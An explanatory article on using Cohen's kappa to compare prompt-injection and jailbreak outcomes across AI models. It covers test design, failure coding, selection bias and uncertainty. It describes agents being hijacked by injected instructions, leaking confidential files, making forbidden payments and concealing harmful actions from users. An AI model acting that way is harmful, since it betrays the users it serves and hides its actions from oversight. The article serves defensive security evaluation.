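# Using Cohen's kappa to tell structural vulnerabilities from model-specific failures

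## What agreement between models is meant to show

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In AI security testing, two models take the place of the raters. An evaluator runs the same attacks on both models and checks whether the same ones succeed. Evaluators often interpret a high kappa as a sign that the models share a weakness, and a low kappa as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses.

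Two models that each fail in 50 of 100 test cases may fail in the same 50, or in opposite halves, so that every attack that works on one does not work on the other. Their failures may also be unrelated, which is a case between these two extremes. The failure rate is 50% in every case, so an evaluator who has only the rates cannot tell which it is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about ordinary benchmarks, where two models with 50% accuracy may get completely different questions wrong.

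| How the failures fall | Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Neither fails | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same scenarios | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Independently (on average) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| In opposite halves | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing which row applies would help whoever has to fix the problem. In the first row, it makes sense to look for something both systems depend on, while in the last, each developer probably has separate work to do.

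### Scenarios, graders and the outcome table

An attack scenario is a fixed test case in which an adversary tries to make a model do something it should not. Many scenarios use prompt injection, in which the adversary plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. The model fails the scenario if the attack succeeds.

A model acts on the world through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. So a failure is a failure of the combination, and two models that run in the same scaffold share part of what is being tested.

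A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether each run counts as a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the grader from the ideal criterion it stands in for, and warn that the stand-in is often highly imperfect. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks in low-resource languages (languages with little text to train on) succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when graded by a keyword-matching program, but 2.7% of the time when graded by a language model following published scoring instructions. The choice of grader also affects agreement between models, because two models that each fail 96% of the time must have the same outcome in at least 92% of scenarios, even if they have nothing in common.

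The failure rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of scenarios in which a model fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a large public competition and gives rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are based on about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the attempts cannot all be paired one to one.

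Pairing the models' outcomes requires a table with one row per scenario and one column per model, where each cell records whether the model failed. The average of a column is that model's failure rate. Measuring agreement means comparing two columns row by row, which can't be done from the failure rates alone.

### Matching rates in SafetyDrift

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts when an agent is about to break a safety rule through steps that each look harmless, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary outside the company. Its 40 tasks are ordinary office and technical work with no adversary, so they are not strictly attack scenarios, but the same reasoning about agreement between models applies. Most of the runs used Claude Sonnet. To check whether the problem was specific to that model, Dhodapkar and Pishori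 added 19 runs of Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer, on 20 of the tasks, five from each of four categories.

The rates matched closely. Haiku and Sonnet both broke the rules in 60% of runs on data handling and in 100% on research and communication. The rates were 0% for Haiku and 2% for Sonnet in system administration, and 0% and 5% in code debugging. Dhodapkar and Pishori took this as consistent with the violations coming from the structure of the tasks and the pattern of tool access rather than from the behaviour of one model. They also said that 19 runs are too few for statistical significance and that the idea needs testing on more varied model families.

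Even apart from the small sample, matching violation rates don't show that two models fail on the same tasks. Nineteen runs over 20 tasks is about one run per task, so Haiku's 60% on data handling presumably means three violations in five tasks. Suppose one pass of Sonnet over the same five tasks also produced three violations. The two sets of violations must share at least one task and may share all three, so the models' outcomes could match on all five tasks or on only one. Matching outcomes across scenarios is much harder to get by accident than matching rates, because many outcomes have to coincide instead of a single number.

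In the other three categories, both models failed every task or none, so equal rates do mean that they agreed on every task, though the grader may have produced part of that agreement. Its rules record a violation whenever an agent accesses sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network. A task that involves reading client files and then writing to the client can meet that description whichever model does it. Dhodapkar and Pishori concede that the rules don't check whether the agent removed the sensitive parts before sending, and that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. Haiku itself also graded the roughly 15% of steps that the rules left open.

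### From agreement to structure

A structural vulnerability is a weakness that arises from something the tested models share, such as a protocol, a way of reading input or a training source. A model-specific failure depends on one model's own training or behaviour and does not recur across models. The argument that leads from agreement to a structural vulnerability goes like this:

1. The models face the same scenarios.
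2. They fail together more often than chance predicts, given how often each of them fails.
3. The excess comes from something the models share.
4. So the weakness will recur in other models.

Kappa addresses only the second premise. It takes the share of scenarios on which two models have the same outcome, subtracts the share expected if they failed independently at their own rates, and divides the result by the largest value it could have. Identical outcomes give 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and failures on opposite halves of the scenarios, as in the opening example, give −1. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes a second model that copies the first model's outcome in some share of scenarios and otherwise fails at random at its usual rate. If the two models have equal failure rates, kappa is the share copied.

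Whether the first premise holds depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. The premise also requires the grader to apply the same standard to both columns, because otherwise they do not describe the same thing. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing attack success rates requires that the underlying quantities be comparable and the measurements valid. Both conditions seem just as necessary for comparing rows.

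Most of the problems are with the third premise. Models might fail on the same cases because they share a protocol or training data, but also because they run in the same scaffold, the same grader misjudges them in the same way, or some attacks are hard for any system to resist. A high kappa is compatible with all of these explanations. Even perfect agreement need not mean that two systems work the same way internally. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, use different procedures to sort a list but always return the same result.

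Agreement between models matters less when an evaluator has other evidence about the cause. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports tests of defences on two models, DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 30 malicious and 20 benign cases. One defence held the attack success rate at zero for both models, which the paper calls a structural result. Another defence, which hardened the model against injected instructions, had a different effect on each model, which the paper calls a matter of model luck. The stronger evidence for the structural reading is that attacks failed under the first defence even though a model complied with injected instructions at a rate of 0.317, which suggests that the protection is outside the model. The matching zeros alone would be weak evidence because only two models were tested.

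The fourth premise is a prediction about untested models, and the evidence so far is mixed. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often an injection that hijacked one model also hijacked another. Injections that worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Some of that gap follows from the failure rates alone, because almost any injection carries over to a model that fails often. Still, whether a weakness recurs depends on which model the evaluator starts from. Kappa doesn't capture this because it gives one value for each pair of models, regardless of order.

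### Where the statistic comes from

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how reliably two people, such as physicians, sort the same cases into categories. Early studies reported only the proportion of cases on which the two agreed. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) call this clearly inadequate in *Beyond kappa*, a review of such measures, because some agreement would occur by chance even if neither person had any systematic basis for the labels. Cohen's correction for chance assumes that the raters work independently. It also lets each rater use the categories at a different rate, so it can be applied to models with different failure rates.

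Sixty years later, in *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used the statistic to compare mistakes. They wanted to know whether image classifiers and people recognise objects by the same strategy. Accuracy cannot settle this, because two systems can be equally accurate in different ways. So they recorded only whether each observer's label was right or wrong, computed kappa on that, and called the result error consistency. In their view, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems share a strategy.

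Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection with ten human observers. The main tests used 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system.

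The classifiers were very similar. The highest kappa for any pair, 0.793, came from two networks of different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On the shape-and-texture images, pairs of humans averaged 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, reached only 0.068 with humans. Although CORnet-S is biologically inspired, its kappa with humans was no higher (0.066), and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

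This is close to the pattern that evaluators of attacks look for, in which systems of different design fail on the same inputs. The shared training set is an obvious possible cause, but the comparison among the 16 networks could not test this because all of them were trained on ImageNet. A side experiment came closer to testing this by varying the training data. Among networks trained on different amounts of restyled images, those that relied more on shape agreed more with humans, up to a value of 0.195.

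Agreement between machines and people is no longer near zero. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer vision models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) used a test of visual grouping, on which the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59 with human observers, compared with about 0.49 between one human and another. The tasks differ, so these figures do not form a trend.

A single kappa value is also less certain than three decimal places suggest. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to well-known results in this field, the general gap between humans and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. It would be much wider with a set of 30 attacks.

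Goel and colleagues applied the idea to language models and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They first had to modify the measure, because error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. A table of attack outcomes has the same limitation, since if one model forwards a confidential file and another deletes it, both are recorded as "failure".

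## Recording one outcome for each model and scenario

Before filling in an outcome table, an evaluator has to decide what to hold fixed in each row, what to count as a failure, which scenarios to keep and how many times to run them. Any of these decisions can change kappa substantially, even if the models stay the same.

### The same text or the same goal

An evaluator can give every model the same attack text. Or the evaluator can fix only the goal, such as making an agent leak a file, and let an attacker search separately for wording that works on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack "direct" if the attacker developed it on the model under test, and "transfer" if it comes from a different model.

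Agreement measures whether the models fail on the same inputs if both receive identical text, but if attacks are re-optimised for each model, it measures whether an attacker can reach the same goals on both, whatever the wording. For example, an evaluator with ten goals could test both models on one standard text per goal, and also run a separate search for each model and goal.

| Models | Attack | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails | Kappa |
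|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Standard text | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.43 |
| Pair 1 | Separate search | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Pair 2 | Standard text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Pair 2 | Separate search | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.67 |

In pair 1, no text works on both models, but a persistent attacker gets both to fail on the same six goals. In pair 2, two texts work on both models and the rest work on neither, while a search finds four more weaknesses in each model, none of them shared.

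Published tests use both designs. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, reports a test with identical text. The researchers built 10,093 altered inputs on one model, Jev, and replayed them on five others without further tuning. Success rates generally fell on the other five, as expected, because the text was tuned to Jev. Agreement between two of the five would therefore be easier to interpret than agreement between Jev and any of them.

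Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, fixed the goals instead. He used 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models, with an attacker model writing jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals). In the more elaborate of the two methods used on all three models, the attacker rewrote its prompts in response to the target's replies. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 26.7% of attempts on phishing and ransomware, where Fable 5 failed three times and Fable 5.1 never did. Fable 5.1 was worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Franco concludes that the three models' failures mostly don't overlap. He reports failure rates by topic rather than paired outcomes for each request, but if one model never fails on a topic, it can't share any failures there with another model.

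When attacks are re-optimised for each model, the recorded outcome depends on the attacker as well as the target. Franco used one attacker model for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one for Fable 5.1, and he warns that comparisons between the two Fable models reflect both target and attacker. A stronger attacker would add failures only to the column of the model it was used against.

Re-optimising also tends to raise failure rates. In *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks, the method that transferred best succeeded 57.65% of the time on average when aimed at a model directly, and about 43% of the time when carried over from another model. Higher failure rates change the agreement expected by chance. For two models that fail equally often, chance agreement falls as the failure rate rises to 50%, then rises again.

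An evaluator who suspects a flaw in how models process input should use the same attack text on every model, preferably text that wasn't developed on any of the models in the table. Attacks re-optimised for each model are better for testing whether the models protect the same things. If the budget allows both, the results should go in separate tables.

### What counts as a failure

Attacks often succeed only in part. The prompt-injection competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* usually counted an attack as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also concealed it about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Counting the action alone would roughly double Gemini's recorded failures and quadruple Opus's.

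The definition of failure can determine whether a weakness looks universal. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest with cash prizes. The targets were 14 models, each acting as a payment agent in a simulated bank. At one policy level, 809 of 1,293 attacks led all 14 models to request a payment. If a request counts as a failure, every model failed on those 809 attacks. But all 809 ended in payments to a recipient that the policy allowed. When Uchibeke counted only payments to forbidden recipients, no attack at the three levels with restricted recipients succeeded against more than five of the 14 models.

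A model can also avoid harm because it is too weak to cause any. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents at 700 moments when the next tap could, for example, approve a payment or grant a permission. Some cases involved harmful instructions or deceptive screens, while others were ordinary tasks with no adversary. The researchers recorded whether the agent took the safe action, took the unsafe action, or did nothing relevant to the decision.

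On the 684 moments that a program could score, AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action 9.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%. Gemini took the safe action 62.0% of the time, compared with 19.0% for AutoGLM, which did nothing relevant in the remaining 71.5% of cases. A table that records only harm would omit this difference and make the two models look about equally safe.

In the 77 scored cases that test resistance to traps, AutoGLM was always "incapable", meaning it did nothing relevant. Gemini was "safe" in 50, "unsafe" in 4 and "incapable" in 23. If the evaluator merges "safe" with "incapable", the two models have the same outcome in 73 cases, or 95%. If the evaluator keeps the three outcomes separate, the models match in 23 cases, or 30%.

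Kappa is zero under either coding here, because AutoGLM's column never varies. In less extreme cases merging can push kappa in either direction, as two made-up pairs of models show:

| Models | Rows used | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak, B strong | All 100, merged | 15 | 0 | 35 | 50 | 0.30 |
| A weak, B strong | The 30 where both can act | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1.00 |
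| Both weak | All 100, merged | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0.38 |
| Both weak | The 40 where both can act | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |

If one model is weak, merging hides that the two models make identical choices whenever both can act. If both are weak, merging counts their shared inability to use the software as agreement.

Tang and colleagues have good evidence that failing to take any relevant action mostly reflects a lack of capability. Across the eight agents, the ability to take any relevant action correlated at 0.906 with performance on ordinary phone tasks. When the researchers removed the screenshots in a 200-case test on five models, the average share of irrelevant actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, while unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the models looked safer because they couldn't see the screen. However, restricting the table to rows where both models can act favours easy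 scenarios and leaves each pair of models with a different set of rows.

Invalid and blocked runs need similar care. In Uchibeke's test, providers' input filters stopped 582 runs before the model saw the prompt, and 538 of these were runs of GPT-6 Astra. He counted the blocked runs as runs without a transfer, which is reasonable for judging the product a customer would buy but doesn't show how the model would have responded. Franco also counted empty replies as non-failures, and Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of attempts while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. Under the adaptive attack, Fable 5 failed on 5.0% of all attempts and Opus 4.8 on 8.5%, but their failure rates were 9.7% and 10.1% over the attempts they answered.

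### Which scenarios to keep

Discarding attacks that no model falls for can make the table unusable for measuring agreement. Evaluators like to discard these attacks because they seem like a waste of money.

For *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) built a program that rewrites a prompt up to five times, stopping when the target model gives a wrong answer, breaks an instruction or misuses a tool. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, failed on all 45 starting prompts. Khandelwal then ran 15 of the successful rewrites on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. From a preliminary manual review, he reports that a "substantial fraction" worked there too, and concludes that they exploit general patterns of behaviour rather than the weaknesses of a small model.

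Kappa can't test this conclusion, because the smaller model failed on all 15 prompts. If the larger model fails on a share *q* of the prompts, the two models agree on that same share. Chance agreement is 1 × *q* for failures plus 0 × (1 − *q*) for non-failures, which is also *q*. Observed agreement minus chance agreement is therefore zero, so kappa is 0 whether the larger model fails on 3 prompts or on 14. If it fails on all 15, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

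The share *q* is still useful, but it needs a comparison because the larger model might fail on some of the starting prompts without any attack. Those prompts contain conflicting demands, such as a summary in exactly three sentences that is also a detailed explanation. The missing rows are rewrites that did not break the smaller model. Khandelwal's program produced some of these, since prompts about following instructions took 2.4 attempts on average. Running them on the larger model would show whether it fails more often on the attacks that broke the smaller one. An unrelated second model would also help, because Llama 3.3 70B is from the same family as the smaller model and had already served as the main attacker and as one of the three graders.

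Pooling the attacks that broke either of two models does not solve the problem, because the pool contains no scenario that both models resist, and without such scenarios kappa cannot be above zero. For example, if 80 of 100 pooled attacks break both models, 10 break only A and 10 break only B, kappa is −0.11.

With many models the effect is weaker, because an attack that broke a third model may fail against both members of a pair. The competition's benchmark covers many models and consists of 2,679 attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, all of which had succeeded at least once. The organisers reran every attack on every model, including the one it had originally broken, and many failed the second time. A fresh run therefore prevents a constant column, although the scenarios still over-represent the weaknesses of the models they came from.

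The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Comparing Qwen with a closed model on this set will show almost no agreement, because the organisers selected the attacks for this difference in outcome.

Missing cells are a less obvious form of selection. Several models in the competition could not process images, so they faced only 2,449 of the 2,679 attacks. *DecisionRobust* counts only inputs that a model handles correctly before the attack, so the denominator differs between models. Two models can only be compared on the rows where both have an outcome.

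### Which rows are independent

A large table can contain little evidence, as Uchibeke's results show. At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, he ran 76,842 evaluations with nothing between the model and the payment tool. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of them. These came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions that supplied the attacks, and one session accounted for 67. Uchibeke describes this as closer to two dozen people finding something, and one person finding it repeatedly.

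Near-copies of a scenario can shift kappa by counting one idea many times. If 20 unrelated scenarios fall five in each cell of the two-by-two table, kappa is 0. Adding 20 rewordings of one attack that breaks both models raises kappa to 0.33, although we have learned only that both models still fail that attack when it is rephrased.

If the copies are spread evenly over all scenarios, kappa stays the same but looks far more certain than it is. A common approximation from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent rows by dividing the total number of rows by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of rows in each group of related scenarios and *r* is the correlation within a group. For example, 100 rows in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 12 independent rows.

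Uchibeke dealt with this by resampling whole sessions instead of single evaluations when he computed confidence intervals. The difference can be very large. He also tested the models with his own company's check in place to block forbidden payments, and found no forbidden payment in 69,297 evaluations. Treating every evaluation as independent puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.0043%. Treating each of the 790 sessions as a single observation puts it at 0.38%, nearly 90 times as high.

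Removing exact duplicates can still leave closely related attacks in the data. After the competition's organisers removed them, they found a family of 63 successful attacks, nearly identical in wording and all written by one participant, that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. This breadth is good evidence that the template works widely, but the 63 attacks still represent only one template when estimating agreement. Evaluators should therefore record who wrote each attack, in which session and from what template, so that they can group related rows later.

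### One run or several

Models usually give varying answers to the same prompt, so a model may fail a scenario on one run and pass it on the next. An evaluator who runs the scenario several times can keep the outcome of one run, take the majority outcome, record a failure if any run fails, or record the share of runs that fail.

These rules give very different results. Suppose two models each fail 80% of the time in half of the scenarios and 20% of the time in the other half, with the same scenarios in each half for both models. Runs are otherwise independent. On average the table would give:

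| Rule | Each model's failure rate | Same outcome | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 50% | 68% | 0.36 |
| Majority of 5 runs | 50% | 89% | 0.78 |
| Any failure in 5 runs | 84% | 78% | 0.20 |
| Any failure in 20 runs | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Exactly the same scenarios are hard for both models, but random variation in single runs hides much of this. A majority vote across runs removes most of that variation, but it records a scenario that fails 40% of the time as safe, which makes little sense for a payment agent. Recording a failure if any run fails is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying, but with enough runs nearly every model and scenario pair is recorded as a failure.

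Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the any-failure rule: an attack that succeeds with probability *p* on each try succeeds at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 98%. They chose 392 because an earlier study had compared the best of 392 responses under one attack method (89% reported success) with a single response under another (31%). Two columns with different numbers of tries would be unfair to compare for the same reason. Re-optimised attacks usually follow the any-failure rule by default, because the search stops when an attempt succeeds.

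An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance on each independent attempt, attacks would have succeeded in about 98% of scenarios by the 20th. So some scenarios are probably much harder to break than others, which a single overall rate doesn't show.

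Storing the share of failed runs keeps the most information. Ordinary kappa needs a yes or no in each cell, which the evaluator can get by applying one of the other rules to the stored results. The shares also give a steadier estimate of single-run agreement because they use every run. If two models fail a scenario with frequencies *a* and *b*, independent runs of each match with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the evaluator averages this over scenarios.

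### Checklist

- State whether a row fixes the text or only the goal. For re-optimised attacks, use the same attacker model and search budget for every target.
- Write down what counts as a failure before the first run, including what happens when a model complies in part or carries out the act but tells the user.
- Use separate codes for safe, failed, incapable, blocked and invalid runs. Compute agreement with and without the incapable and blocked ones.
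- Choose scenarios without looking at the tested models' outcomes, and keep those that every model resists. If one model's failures decided the selection, leave that model out of the pairs.
- Compare two models only on rows that both of them ran, and report how many there are.
- Label each row with its author, session, template and goal, and treat related rows as a group when computing uncertainty.
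- Run every model the same number of times and store each run with its transcript, so that a different rule or grader can be applied later.

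## Computing kappa for two models and for a panel

Once two models have an outcome in every row, kappa needs only four counts: the scenarios in which both models fail, those in which only A fails, those in which only B fails, and those in which neither fails. Suppose 100 scenarios give this result:

| | B fails | B does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A does not fail | 10 | 40 | 50 |
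| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The models have the same outcome in 80 scenarios, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each model fails half the time. If they kept those rates but failed independently, both would fail in 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of the scenarios and neither would fail in another 0.25, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Then

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

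The models' agreement rate is 0.30 higher than chance predicts. Agreement can't go above 1, so the largest possible excess is 0.50, and the models reach 60% of it.

Standard software computes kappa from the two columns. For example, *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), which compares how language models label descriptions of laboratory tests, uses a function from the Python library scikit-learn. The four counts are still worth keeping, because they can't be recovered from kappa alone.

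### Kappa as a covariance

A second form of the formula makes it easier to see what changes kappa. Let *a* be the share of scenarios in which both models fail, *b* the share in which only A fails, *c* the share in which only B fails, and *d* the share in which neither fails. A's failure rate is pA = *a* + *b*, and B's is pB = *a* + *c*.

Observed agreement is *a* + *d*. The four shares sum to 1, so *d* = 1 − pA − pB + *a*, and observed agreement equals 1 − pA − pB + 2*a*. Chance agreement is pA × pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB), which expands to 1 − pA − pB + 2 × pA × pB. Subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement leaves 2(*a* − pA × pB).

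The part in brackets is the covariance of the two outcomes: how much more often the models fail together than they would if they failed independently. One minus chance agreement can be rearranged in the same way, which gives

κ = 2·Cov / (pA(1 − pB) + pB(1 − pA)).

In the example, Cov = 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and κ = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 as before.

The denominator is never negative, so kappa has the same sign as the covariance. The covariance also equals pB times the difference between A's failure rate in the scenarios that B fails and A's overall failure rate. In the example, A fails 80% of the scenarios that B fails, compared with 50% overall. Kappa is zero when B's failures carry no information about A's, and negative when A fails less often than usual in the scenarios that B fails.

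Covariance can also be written as *ad* − *bc*. If the evaluator includes only attacks that broke at least one of the two models, *d* is zero and the covariance is −*bc*, so kappa can't be positive.

Kappa can be zero for the whole table even when the two models' outcomes are strongly related within each type of attack. Suppose 50 scenarios use emails and 50 use web pages. On the emails the models always have the same outcome, with 25 joint failures, and on the web pages they always have opposite outcomes, with each model failing 25 times. The full table then has 25 scenarios in each cell and a kappa of 0, although kappa is 1 for emails and −1 for web pages. Evaluators should therefore also compute kappa for each type of attack that has enough scenarios.

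The lowest possible kappa also depends on the failure rates. It is −1 only if both models fail in exactly half of the scenarios. If each fails in 10%, the minimum is −0.11, which occurs when they never fail together. At low failure rates, a kappa just below zero can therefore represent the greatest disagreement possible.

### The link to phi

The ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two columns of ones and zeros, is called phi. It uses the same covariance with a different denominator:

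φ = Cov / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)).

If the models have the same failure rate *p*, both formulas reduce to Cov / (*p*(1 − *p*)), so kappa and phi are equal. If the rates differ, kappa is closer to zero than phi unless both measures are zero. So a difference in failure rates counts as disagreement more strongly in kappa than in phi.

Reporting both kappa and phi shows how much the mismatch in rates matters. The mismatch hardly matters if kappa is 0.30 and phi is 0.32, but it does matter if kappa is 0.09 and phi is 0.22.

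### The ceiling set by unequal failure rates

Those last two values come from a model A that fails in 90 of 100 scenarios and a model B that fails in 30, where all 30 are among A's 90. The overlap could not be larger. Yet the models have the same outcome in only 40 scenarios, the 30 that both fail and the 10 that neither fails. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.34, so

κ = (0.40 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.09.

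This is the highest value possible at these failure rates. A fails 60 more times than B, so the two models must disagree on the other 60 scenarios.

For any two failure rates, the highest possible kappa is 2 / (1 + *R*), where *R* is the larger odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) divided by the smaller. Here the odds are 9 and 0.43, so *R* is 21 and the ceiling is 2/22.

| A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Highest possible kappa |
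|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.09 |
| 8.5% | 0.5% | 0.10 |

The last row uses the highest and lowest failure rates from the public prompt-injection competition, those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Two models with these rates would have a kappa of at most 0.10 on a shared set of attacks, even if every attack that broke the stronger model also broke the weaker one.

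This can distort comparisons between pairs of models. Klein and colleagues found this problem in research on human and machine vision, where some earlier studies compared people with networks whose accuracy was very different from theirs. Two people usually have similar accuracy, so their kappa has a higher maximum and tends to be higher for that reason alone. The same could happen with attacks. If two models from one developer fail at similar rates and a model from another developer fails far less often, the first two may have a higher kappa with each other than with the third just because their failure rates are closer.

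Dividing kappa by its ceiling shows how close the overlap is to its maximum, but the result is very unstable when the ceiling is low. The pair above would get 1.00 because its overlap is as large as it can be. If just one of B's 30 failures fell outside A's 90, kappa would drop from 0.09 to 0.06 and the adjusted value from 1.00 to 0.67. Phi also has a low ceiling at these rates, 0.22, so it doesn't solve the problem. It is clearer to report kappa, its ceiling and the four counts.

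Klein and colleagues suggest dealing with the problem when designing the test. In their copying model, where one model repeats some of a reference model's outcomes, kappa is the share copied times a factor that depends on both failure rates. The factor is 1 if the rates are equal, or if the reference model fails in exactly half of the scenarios, whatever the other model's rate. An evaluator who compares many models with one reference could therefore use a pilot test to find an attack strength at which the reference fails about half the time, then draw fresh scenarios at that strength.

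Unequal failure rates lower the maximum possible kappa, but they can also raise the actual value. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for the same observed agreement, kappa is lower for two judges who use the categories at similar rates than for two who don't. For example, two models might have the same outcome in 60 of 100 scenarios. If both fail 50 times, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20. If one fails 70 times and the other 30, chance agreement is 0.42 and kappa is 0.31.

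The two effects are compatible because kappa cannot exceed 0.31 when the failure rates are 70% and 30%, while the first pair's kappa could have reached 1. The second pair's failures overlap as much as those rates allow, which is more than we would expect if the models failed independently.

### How uncertain the value is

An evaluator usually wants to know about a wider class of attacks than the ones in the table. A different sample of similar scenarios would give a different kappa. With *n* independent scenarios, a rough 95% margin is

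1.96 × √(observed × (1 − observed)) / ((1 − chance) × √*n*).

For the first example, the margin of error is 1.57 / √*n*, or ±0.29 with 30 scenarios and ±0.09 with 300. A kappa of 0.60 from 30 scenarios is therefore compatible with true values from about 0.31 to 0.89.

This shortcut treats chance agreement as known exactly, although it depends on estimated failure rates. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt pointed out in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (1969) that the published formulas were wrong and usually overstated the standard error, and they gave valid formulas for large samples. The shortcut agrees with the corrected formula at failure rates of 50%, but at 10%, with a kappa of 0.60, its margin of error is about 6% too wide.

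A low failure rate matters much more than the choice between these formulas. The corrected formula gives these margins for a kappa of 0.60:

| Scenarios | Both models fail 50% | Both models fail 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.29 | ±0.48 |
| 100 | ±0.16 | ±0.27 |
| 300 | ±0.09 | ±0.15 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 | ±0.08 |

Each model in the top right cell fails only about three times, so a large-sample formula is unreliable there. The column still shows why testing strong models requires many more scenarios than testing weak ones.

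### Resampling scenarios

Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A program draws *n* rows at random from a table of *n* scenarios, putting each row back after drawing it, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. It computes kappa on the new table and repeats the process, typically thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval. Each row has to stay whole, because shuffling the two columns separately would destroy the agreement.

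When they applied this to a well-known ranking of 52 vision models by their agreement with people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbour's. On a second benchmark, Brain-Score, one model came out ahead, but any of the top ten could have been second. Nobody had stored the original outcomes for that benchmark, so they had to simulate outcomes with the copying model instead of resampling the real ones. This is a good reason to publish the full outcome table of an attack test along with the failure rates.

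Before a test, the evaluator can also use the copying model to choose two failure rates, a kappa and a number of scenarios, simulate many tables and see how widely the estimates spread. Based on such simulations, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%. For attacks, that would mean failure rates around 25%, and no lower than 10%. All the models in the prompt-injection competition failed less often than that.

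The bootstrap also has problems with small tables and extreme failure rates. If a model fails only twice in 30 scenarios, about one resample in eight contains neither failure. The model's column is then constant, so kappa is zero or undefined. Klein and colleagues found that these cases pull the estimates below the true value. The evaluator should report the number of undefined resamples.

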